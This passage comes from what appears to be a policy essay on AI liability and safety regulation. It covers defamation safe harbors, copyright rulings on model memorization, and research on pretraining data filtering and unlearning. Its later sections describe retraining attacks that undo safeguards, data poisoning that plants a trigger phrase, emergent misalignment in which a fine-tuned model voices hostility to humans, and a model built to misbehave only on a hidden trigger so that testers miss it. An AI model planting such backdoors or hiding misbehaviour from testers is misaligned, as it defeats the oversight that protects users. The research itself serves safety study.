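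A law that required a chatbot never to repeat a falsehood about someone would be nearly impossible to obey without blocking the person's name. A duty to reduce repetition to a stated rate would be more realistic, but the person who complained could not verify compliance by asking the chatbot once or twice.

### Adapting the safe harbor to AI

A safe harbor is attractive only to a company that would otherwise be liable. In the United States, whether an AI developer would be liable depends partly on section 230, which protects companies only for information that somebody else provided. If an AI answer counts as such information, a developer can ignore complaints about defamation without becoming liable.

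Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that AI should not have blanket immunity, and that whether immunity applies depends on technical details of how a system works. For instance, an exact quotation from a web page comes from another provider, while the model itself made up the embezzlement charge against Walters. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) treats Google's AI overviews, the summaries above its search results, as a clearer case for liability than social media feeds, where a company only arranges what other people wrote. The Delaware ruling doesn't settle whether section 230 protects AI output, because none of Google's three arguments for dismissal relied on it.

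Henderson and colleagues are reluctant to grant immunity, and hosts' past conduct supports that reluctance. X ignored reports of nudity in 2024, when no federal law required it to act on them.

German courts take a different approach, in which a duty of care begins with a notice. The country's highest civil court held in 2013 that Google was responsible for its own autocomplete suggestions but generally had to act only after learning of a possible violation. In 2018 the court held that a search engine must act on a specific notice of an obvious violation. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains the underlying distinction between indirect liability, long applied to search engines, and direct liability for one's own interference.

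In May 2026 the Munich regional court, in LG München I (2026), put AI overviews in the second category. Google's overview had accused a publisher of running subscription scams and connected it with companies that none of the linked pages associated with it. The court decided that this was Google's own statement, so neither the protection for hosts nor the one for search engines applied. It left open whether the duty starts only with a notice, since the publisher had complained twice. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because Google could compare the overview with its sources. A narrower duty would also leave victims with nobody to sue, as the linked websites had never made the false claim. The ruling is not final, and Google said it would appeal, as Connor reports for DW.

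Google handled the complaint much as hosts often do. The publisher's lawyers emailed Google on 2 February and were told that the address could not process complaints and that they should use an online form. Eight days later the overview still contained much the same claims, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed to warn readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google attributed the change to machine learning, and it is unclear whether the complaint prompted it. The new text is a far better correction than a name block, because it removes the error without blocking information about the publisher.

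The German approach would do more for victims than section 230 does, but it could repeat the main fault of notice-and-takedown. The Dutch test of false copyright claims found that a company able to check a complaint may still not do so. The Munich injunction allows a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, while suppressing a truthful overview costs Google very little. A publisher that really ran subscription scams could send the same letter, and Google's cheapest response would be to show no overview for searches that combine the publisher's name with "fraud". The court's insistence that Google check complaints would prevent this only if the law also made Google pay heavily for wrongful suppression.

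Yang and Guan (2025) propose another adaptation, in which a company's duties depend on its role. The name blocks illustrate the case for this, because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the chatbot, yet its filter covered only the chatbot. With duties divided by role, the operator of a service could block an output quickly, the developer could investigate whether the model needed fine-tuning, and a website could delete copies that users had posted. Unless someone passed the complaint along, the victim would have to find and write to each company, just as an author whose book is on a pirate site has to complain to the site's host as well as to Google. Small operators could do little beyond blocking, since they often have no access to the model's parameters.

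A counter-notice is harder to adapt. Section 512 requires a host to notify the subscriber whose material it removed, and an AI company could have told Turley that it had blocked his name. But a block on "David Mayer" also affects everyone else with that name and everyone who asks about them. None of these people uploaded anything, so the company has no list of whom to notify.

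## Court rulings on whether the wrong lies in the model or in its output

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than 100 pending copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI. Most challenge the copying of works for training, and a growing number challenge what the models produce. Since November 2025, judges have also had to rule on the trained model itself. Their decisions are evidence on whether courts can distinguish a wrong in how a model was made from a wrong in its output. A safety law that put different duties on training, capability and output would require courts to make similar distinctions.

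### How a model can contain a text

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most training texts leave only a faint trace in its parameters, but some leave a trace strong enough for the model to reproduce the text. Computer scientists call this memorization, and they call getting the text back out extraction. For example, a researcher might type the opening of a novel and check whether the model continues it word for word.

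The model's parameters store statistical relationships that give each possible next token a probability, not a file containing the novel. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and the model picks each one at random according to these probabilities. If the correct token always has a probability of 99%, the model will produce the whole passage 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 61% of the time. At 90% per token, the figure falls to about 0.5%, and at 50% to less than one in a quadrillion. Memorization is therefore a matter of degree, but courts usually have to decide whether something is a copy or not.

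Lemley and Cooper explain that if a model's parameters contain a copy of a song, the developer copies the song by making the model, and anyone who downloads the model copies it again, even if nobody ever asks for the lyrics. Fair use or another exception might still excuse this copying, but an output filter would act too late to prevent it. If only the output is a copy, the developer can avoid infringement by blocking that output.

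### The Munich and London rulings of November 2025

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the models behind ChatGPT, had memorized the lyrics and could reproduce them almost verbatim.

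On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, so OpenAI had copied them both in the model and in ChatGPT's answers (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). The court had compared the lyrics in the training data with the answers and concluded that they were too long and complex to match by chance (PwC's *LG München*). A summary on Mondaq quotes a passage about token probabilities that were "often close to 100%".

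OpenAI relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them. The court accepted that this covered building a dataset, but not the model, because analysis is supposed to yield information about a work, such as patterns, and the model contained the work itself. OpenAI also argued that users were responsible for the answers. According to the law firm CMS, the court held OpenAI responsible as developer and provider.

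The English High Court had ruled a week earlier on Stable Diffusion, the image generator made by Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images had challenged the model's training, the finished model and its outputs. Getty dropped the training claim because it could not show the training took place in the UK, and it dropped the copyright claim over outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts (SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*).

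That left a claim that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the UK. The judge accepted that the law on imported articles could cover something intangible, such as a model (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that the parameters did not store any of Getty's photographs. She called the parameters "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

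| | GEMA v. OpenAI | Getty Images v. Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 November 2025 | 4 November 2025 |
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| Owner's argument about the model | It contains the lyrics | Making it in the UK would have infringed copyright |
| Ruling on the model | It contains copies | It is not an infringing copy |
| Ruling on outputs | They infringe copyright, and OpenAI is responsible | No ruling on copyright; some watermarks infringed trade marks |
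| Appeal | Munich Higher Regional Court | Court of Appeal in London |

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The law firm William Fry points out that Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, so the English judge did not have to weigh evidence like GEMA's. The facts may also have differed. Lemley and Cooper warn against generalizing about memorization, and a language model may well have memorized a hit song while an image generator has memorized few of its training photographs.

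The courts agreed more about outputs, and both rejected the idea that a developer merely supplies a tool. According to Keeling of the law firm Ropes & Gray, Getty won a limited trade mark claim because Stable Diffusion had generated pictures with Getty's watermarks, and the judge held Stability responsible for them rather than the user who typed the prompt.

Both cases are on appeal. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the London judge, Smith (2025), gave Getty permission to appeal her ruling and described the meaning of "infringing copy" as a novel point on which reasonable lawyers may differ. She also had the order record that Getty had abandoned its training claims, so that nobody could later say the court had decided them. Getty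 argues that an infringing copy need not be an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025, Press Gazette). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Getty's abandoned claim also shows a practical weakness of rules on training: a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Safety laws can partly avoid this by making proper training a condition of sale. A regulator would still need evidence from a foreign company about training done before the model entered the country.

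### Later European cases

The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in a case against Suno, an American music generator. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that GEMA tested Suno with six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Each prompt contained the lyrics, the title and a style instruction, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. The outputs still contained recognisable parts of the original music.

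GEMA entered each prompt between four and 176 times, depending on the song. Suno argued that these narrow prompts had caused the similarity. The court replied that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the result, and that the prompts had given no musical instructions. The outputs are persuasive evidence that the model had learned the melodies. Because few people enter the same prompt 176 times, they are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary customer would get one of those melodies.

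Suno also pointed to its duties under the EU's AI Act to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The court held that meeting these duties does not replace permission from the copyright owner, so a company can comply with the Act's rules on training and still infringe copyright through training. The court also denied Suno the safe harbor for hosts because the songs were Suno's own information. It had treated Google's AI overviews the same way in May. The Suno judgment is not final either.

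The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on this question. In its first generative AI case, the Hungarian publisher Like Company says Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles. On 3 November 2026 an Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the court, recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. But he concluded that Gemini's answers may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances.

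When somebody asks Gemini a question, it can look up articles on the web and base its answer on them. This copying is neither training nor output, so Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considers the retrieval of an article separately from the answer. He also gives provisional views on training, in which he separates the preparation of data, the training run and "the trained model in itself". After the hearing, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz (2026) asked in the title of an article whether this was *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*. Retrieval raises a similar difficulty for safety, because a developer could keep dangerous instructions out of the training data and the chatbot could still find them online.

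### Training and fair use in the United States

American courts have so far considered mainly whether training is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was fair use and called it "quintessentially transformative", as PYMNTS reports. He also approved the scanning of print books that Anthropic had bought. He treated the company's collection of pirated books separately and did not excuse it. Anthropic later settled the claim over those books.

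Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he warned that AI training could weaken the incentive to write. Meta won largely because the authors who sued had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria also rejected a claim that Meta's model was a derivative work, or adaptation, of the books. However, Lemley and Cooper stress that no American court has yet decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it memorized.

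Neither case involved infringing output. The Munich court considered this the crucial difference when it rejected Suno's fair use defence under American law, since Suno's model could generate music substantially similar to the originals. If American judges reason the same way, a model's output will help determine whether its training was lawful. A good output filter would then strengthen a developer's defence of its training, even though the filter doesn't change how the model was trained.

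The first American appeal on AI training shows that developers may be liable for how they train a model even when its output doesn't infringe copyright. Ross Intelligence built a search tool that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. After Thomson Reuters refused to license material from Westlaw, its legal database, Ross bought questions and answers from another company and trained on those (Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*, 2025). The questions and answers drew on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a case.

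Ross asked on appeal whether fair use protects training for a tool that "produced only non-infringing outputs" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*). On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Ross (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*), holding that copyright protects the headnotes and rejecting the fair-use defence. The lower court had relied mainly on Ross's building a substitute for Westlaw. The wrong was therefore copying a rival's work to compete with it, whether or not any of that work reached a customer.

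The reach of the decision is uncertain. Ross's tool did not generate text, and the judges described the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*). In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues that the decision matters for chatbots too. The Authors Alliance, which favors broader fair use, objects to the first half of the ruling. In its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen says the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

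### Can a later repair cure unlawful training?

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that no filter or unlearning method can undo an infringement during training. Even if unlearning worked perfectly, so that the repaired model gave every possible answer with the same probability as a model that never saw the work, they say the developer would still be liable because it broke the law when it copied the work. Unlearning might reduce the penalty, just as returning stolen property may earn a thief a lighter sentence.

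They add that a filter does not change the model's parameters, so anyone with the right tools could still recover the text. This is a good argument about filters, but it is weaker against the perfect unlearning they assume, since a model that behaves exactly as if it had never seen a book would not reproduce the book on request. They would have to show that the text could be recovered by some other means.

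The larger problem with Utsunomiya and colleagues' argument is its premise that training on copyrighted work without permission is infringement. The courts in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* ruled otherwise on the facts before them. If the training was lawful, it needs no remedy, and the only remaining question is whether the model's output infringes. The argument is much stronger for pirated books, or for data that a developer took in breach of a contract. Utsunomiya and colleagues want developers to prove that they obtained their data lawfully, but they also concede that nobody can realistically find and remove every protected work from a web-scale dataset before training.

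*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view and argues that infringement should be judged by outputs, because successful extraction does not prove that a model contains a copy in the legal sense. Researchers have extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book, and Getty got Stable Diffusion to reproduce its watermark with prompts that imitated its own captions. Someone who already has part of a work, and tries hard enough, may recover more than an ordinary user would. Niva Elkin-Koren also helped run the Israeli takedown experiment with paired clips.

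They compare the model to an encrypted file whose key nobody has. The file contains all the information in the original, but arguably isn't a copy, because nobody can read it. They also note that a model can infringe without memorizing any text, for example by writing a new story about a novelist's well-developed character. A test for memorized passages would not detect this kind of infringement.

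The Suno case, decided after their paper, is difficult for this view. GEMA supplied the lyrics but not the music, so the melodies must have come from the model. Haviv and colleagues could still reply that the infringement occurred when Suno's system played them. That reply works while Suno keeps the model on its own servers. If a developer published such a model, a copyright owner who had to wait for infringing songs could pursue only individual users.

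Lemley and Cooper propose a test between these positions. They expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. A model might then contain a copy of a famous novel but not of an obscure one. They think this is the most likely reading of current law but find it unsatisfying as policy, and suggest that lawmakers may need to change it. Lemley disclosed that he had represented the defendants in some of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

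To apply the word "straightforward", a court must make a difficult choice about how many attempts to allow. In the earlier example, a passage whose tokens each had a probability of 90% appeared in full about once in 200 attempts. Someone who tried 176 times, as GEMA did with one song, would have about a 60% chance of getting it at least once. A court would therefore probably find a copy if it allowed 176 attempts, but not if it allowed only one. Better extraction methods could also make a lawful model unlawful without any change to its parameters.

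### How much of this applies to safety

Copyright infringement depends on whether someone copied a work without permission or a legal excuse, while a safety duty depends on whether a model makes harm more likely. A chatbot that has memorized the lyrics of "Atemlos" may infringe copyright, but it endangers nobody. An image generator that can undress a colleague in a photo probably contains no copy of that photo, because the harm comes from its general ability to produce such images.

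If the wrong is an act of copying, it is complete once the copying ends, which supports the legal claim that unlearning comes too late. That claim is weak against a safety duty, which mainly concerns future harm. Unlearning that removed a dangerous ability would remove most of the reason for concern, however the developer had trained the model, though experiments are needed to show whether unlearning can do this. The claim is stronger where the law also punishes the developer for how it obtained the data.

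The courts' method of proof is more useful. The Munich judges inferred what the models contained from their output, without trying to read the parameters, and in the Suno case they also considered how much the prompts had helped. A regulator could test a capability in the same way. The EU's nudification ban already contains a similar idea, since its criteria include whether the banned images are a "reproducible" outcome. Regulators will have to decide how many attempts and how much skill a fair test allows, which is the same problem that Lemley and Cooper's "straightforward" extraction raises.

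The two questions overlap mainly for child sexual abuse material, because possessing a copy is a crime in many countries. If a court applied the Munich reasoning to a model that had memorized such images, possessing its parameters might be illegal. Filtering its output would then be no defence, and everyone who had downloaded the model could be breaking the law.

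## Laboratory tests of training-time measures

A training-time duty is worth having only if developers can control what a model learns and a regulator can check that they did. Researchers have tested this mostly on language models, using biology as the example. Facts about dangerous viruses appear in a fairly small share of training documents, so a developer has some chance of finding and excluding them.

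### Training models without dangerous biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, the team removed documents on "dual-use" biology, which can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and used some of the remaining text twice so that all the models had the same amount of training.

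The filter had two steps:

1. A program searched each document for 6,178 specialised terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory techniques. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks.
2. A small language model, which the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the flagged documents. The filter removed those that scored above a threshold.

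The "strong" filter skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same for most of the training but used both steps for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific papers. Even applying both steps to all the data added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

| Test | Guessing | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
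|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology, all four answers shown | 25% | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dual-use biology, each answer scored separately | 25% | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | Varies | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they could not compare the answers, but they still beat guessing when they could, perhaps because the answers contained clues. In the original version of the biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. A regulator who used the original test could easily mistake skill at multiple choice for dangerous knowledge.

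The team then retrained the models on the missing subject, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model could. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the main rival safeguard, "circuit breaking", which scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic. The same retraining did not give the filtered models the missing biology knowledge. This matters because businesses often fine-tune open-weight models for innocent reasons.

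Still, 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and the team concedes that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They think getting good training data would be harder. The biology test and its companion data sets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Nobody has measured how much the difficulty of getting data would hold back a real attacker.

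The more serious limit is that the filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which a chatbot's web search could supply. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien later warned on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and worried that companies were treating it as sufficient.

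The experiment measured factual knowledge, not whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. The models were also small and much weaker than commercial ones.

### Do the results hold for other models and other harms?

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The filter thus removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

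(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

Anthropic reports the 2.9-percentage-point drop as a 33% reduction, which makes it sound larger. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge to begin with. Filtering did not significantly lower scores for general knowledge, prose or code.

Chen and colleagues also compared several kinds of filter on test documents. The best was a large model that judged each document against written rules. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they tried using it as a second step after a smaller model. This failed, and models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which an AI had written, were too unlike real web pages. A law that set a minimum test score for filters could therefore approve one that doesn't reduce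 a model's ability to answer harmful questions.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data worked better on larger models, in tests of up to 1.8 billion parameters, even though larger models can learn more from the few documents a filter misses. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology by cutting out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model took about 7,000 times as much computation to train as a model with unfiltered data would need to predict medical text equally well. When whole documents were removed, the factor was only about 30.

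Rathi and Radford also tested the worry that a model must be trained on a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more of the other questions. Refusal apparently required only detecting that a question was unfamiliar. The filtered model was worse at distinguishing between medical fields, so a developer could not easily train it to refuse questions on infectious disease but attempt those on neurology.

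All these models are much smaller than BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, and the gap with the leading commercial models is larger still. Public evidence on the largest models comes mostly from developers' own accounts. According to OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model gpt-oss, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a study that found the filtering ineffective in that model. They suggest that success depends on the details of the filter, which developers often don't report.

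The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and personal information among the things the developers filtered for, but its section on filtering also omits the amounts removed and the filter's error rates. The developers left detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

#### Knowledge and behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works for every kind of harm. They discuss experiments in which Maini and colleagues removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, then trained the models to be safe. Some of these models were easier to trick into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no rare facts to insult someone or comply with a harmful request, and can learn the necessary language from ordinary text. Details of how to modify a virus, by contrast,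 come from a small number of documents.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has not worked well for some niche scientific topics, and that it is unclear whether filtering can remove skill at hacking without also removing skill at defending computers.

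This is discouraging for efforts to stop nudification by filtering, because drawing a naked body is a general skill. None of these experiments tested an image generator, so they don't prove Engler's claim that no model-level measure can prevent fake pornography, and the success with biology is weak evidence against it.

### The useful material that filters remove

On test documents, the keyword step in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the dual-use biology. Only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged, depending on the test set, were dual-use biology.

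The error rate on real web pages may be much higher. The strong filter removed 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents, roughly 34.5 million. In another version of the filter, the second-step model scored only 0.94% of the documents, about 3.9 million, above one half. Going by those scores, about 31 million of the documents that the strong filter removed were probably harmless. The second-step model makes mistakes too, and the team chose to remove too much rather than too little. Even so, the error rate would be far higher than for copyright notices, where Urban and colleagues found fault with 28.4% of requests.

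A single mistake by a training filter does much less damage than a wrongful takedown, because the page stays online. The harm falls on people who later use the model, such as a student who gets a poor answer about vaccines. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly reduced their model's performance in biology. Chen and colleagues found that performance in chemistry and biology fell most when their filter was too aggressive. The models in *Deep Ignorance* lost little performance on general tests, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

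Nobody tells authors or users about these removals, and they have no way to object. A counter-notice would achieve little, because a developer can't add a document to a finished model without more training. It would make more sense to appeal the filter's rules. For instance, a virologist might point out that a keyword list excludes most papers on a common childhood disease, and the developer could correct the list before training its next model.

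The economic model of hosts predicts that a developer facing a penalty for missed documents would filter too much, since it loses almost nothing by dropping one more web page. Without a penalty, the developer may prefer to keep nearly everything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which is about the quality of training data and not its safety, finds that a language model can perform best when its training data is left unfiltered.

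#### Removable knowledge

A newer method might avoid some of this loss. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added separate groups of neurons, called modules, to a language model. When the model trained on virology, for example, only the virology module could change. The developer could later delete that module, or keep it for a vetted laboratory. Because each of the four subject modules could be kept or deleted, one training run produced 16 versions of the model.

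Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, and the removed knowledge was about as hard to restore by retraining. Some modular methods also need less complete labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that still works when the developer has identified only half of the harmful examples, a condition under which an ordinary filter would fail.

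Anthropic, which worked on the project with the company AE Studio, has not used the method in any Claude model. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Some dangerous skills may be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate. A developer would have to delete the modules before publishing a model, so researchers who rely on open-weight models would still lose the virology knowledge.

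### Unlearning

A developer may discover a problem only after training, for example when someone complains. Unlearning is an attempt to fix the model without retraining it from scratch. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that the term covers two different aims. One is removal, which means eliminating the effect of particular training data on the parameters. The other is suppression, which means making the model, or the service around it, less likely to produce certain outputs.

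The only straightforward way to remove data's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it. Some methods need less computation because they retrain only part of the model, but the developer usually has to design the original training for them. Others adjust the finished model's parameters so that it imitates one that never saw the data. Most of these were developed for older systems that sort things into fixed categories, and they don't transfer easily to models that write text. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, says that true removal often means changing all the parameters, which is hard in a large model and may make it less useful. It treats suppression as more practical.

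Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model questions, but a model that stops answering correctly may still contain the information. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) looked inside image classifiers (programs that label pictures) after applying 12 major unlearning methods. After most of them, the researchers could restore much of the supposedly forgotten information.

Retraining often restores knowledge that developers tried to remove from a language model. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with a leading unlearning method by retraining each model on medical text until it matched an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the model trained with token filtering needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model. The model trained with entire medical documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as many, so the advantage of filtering depends a lot on how it is done. Bogen and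 colleagues also cite a case where training on unrelated, harmless text brought back knowledge of biological hazards that a model had supposedly unlearned.

A model may produce unwanted output even if the data that developers wanted to exclude was never in its training set. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work. The data contained no unlicensed Disney artwork, but the model could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had shared their own photos of him. Similarly, a model could derive the formula of a toxic molecule from ordinary school chemistry. Removing school chemistry from the training data would prevent this, but few people would accept that loss.

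Good suppression may be enough on a hosted service, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to reverse the suppression. China requires providers to correct illegal output, for instance by further training. The provider of a hosted chatbot can therefore realistically comply if the law accepts suppression. Compliance would be much harder if the law required proof that the information was gone.

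Bogen and colleagues advise judges and lawmakers to define what counts as reasonable effort rather than expect perfect results. They did not expect unlearning to improve much soon. The removable modules of 2026 don't really contradict that forecast, since the developer must decide before training what it may later want to delete.

### Harm from data that looks harmless

Filtering assumes that somebody can recognise bad data by reading it. Three lines of research in 2025 showed that this can fail.

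Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the resulting model's answers were harmful or hostile, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. An inspector reading the training data would have found insecure code but no hostility towards people.

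In a second version, the user asked for the flawed code to use in a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The effect of an example thus depends on its context as well as its content, which makes it hard to write a list of forbidden data. The test questions were chosen to reveal misbehaviour, so the one-in-five rate does not apply to ordinary use.

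Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that one model could pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes shows a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues passed on harmful behaviour in a similar way, even after removing numbers with sinister associations.

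In the original experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the danger is narrower than it first seemed, though many people fine-tune models this way. Records of where the data came from would help more here than inspecting its content, because an inspector could at least learn from them that a misbehaving model had generated the numbers.

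The third problem is deliberate sabotage of the training data, or data poisoning. In *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (2025), Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The number needed stayed roughly the same as the models and their training data grew. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a more harmful behaviour or affect a much larger model.

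China's minimum manual check of 4,000 random training items would almost certainly miss poisoning on this scale. If 250 of the 410 million pretraining documents in *Deep Ignorance* were poisoned, the chance that such a sample would include even one is

4,000 × 250 / 410,000,000 ≈ 0.24%.

The automatic check of 10% of the data would cover about 25 of the poisoned documents, but it would help only if the program detected them. A developer could limit the risk by using fewer sources that strangers can edit, although this would also exclude useful data.

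### What a regulator could check

A regulator can fairly easily find out whether a developer ran a filter, on what data, and how much it removed. Records of this would improve on what most developers publish. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risks. A legal duty could require developers to show the records to a regulator without making them public.

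An inspector could not tell from the records whether the filter worked, as Anthropic's failed two-step filter demonstrates. The inspector would have to examine samples of both the retained and the removed text. The removed text is sensitive because a filter for dangerous biology gathers that material in one place. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but kept the removed documents private for this reason.

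Training the same model with and without the filter gives the clearest evidence of what the filter achieved. The computing contract for all the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000. Repeating the pretraining of a leading commercial model to check a filter would cost far more, and regulators are unlikely to demand it. Removable modules would make the comparison cheaper, since a tester could switch one on and off in the same model.

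Fine-tuning may be easier to inspect than pretraining. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and could identify the subject from the difference. An inspector with both versions of a model could use this method to check a developer's account of its fine-tuning. Narrow training is probably the easiest case, though, and commercial developers usually mix many subjects together.

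The remaining option is to test the finished model, including by retraining it on the forbidden subject to see how quickly the knowledge returns. This measures the result the public cares about, and it works even if the developer's records are false. But it is a test of capability, so a law that relied on it would in practice impose a capability duty, with filtering as one way to comply. Testing can also miss misbehavior. Betley and colleagues made a version of their model that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might recover more than theirs did.

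## Tests of filters and other output-time measures

A company that hosts a model can check each request and response instead of removing the model's dangerous knowledge. The best-documented filters of this kind come from Anthropic, which built them to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

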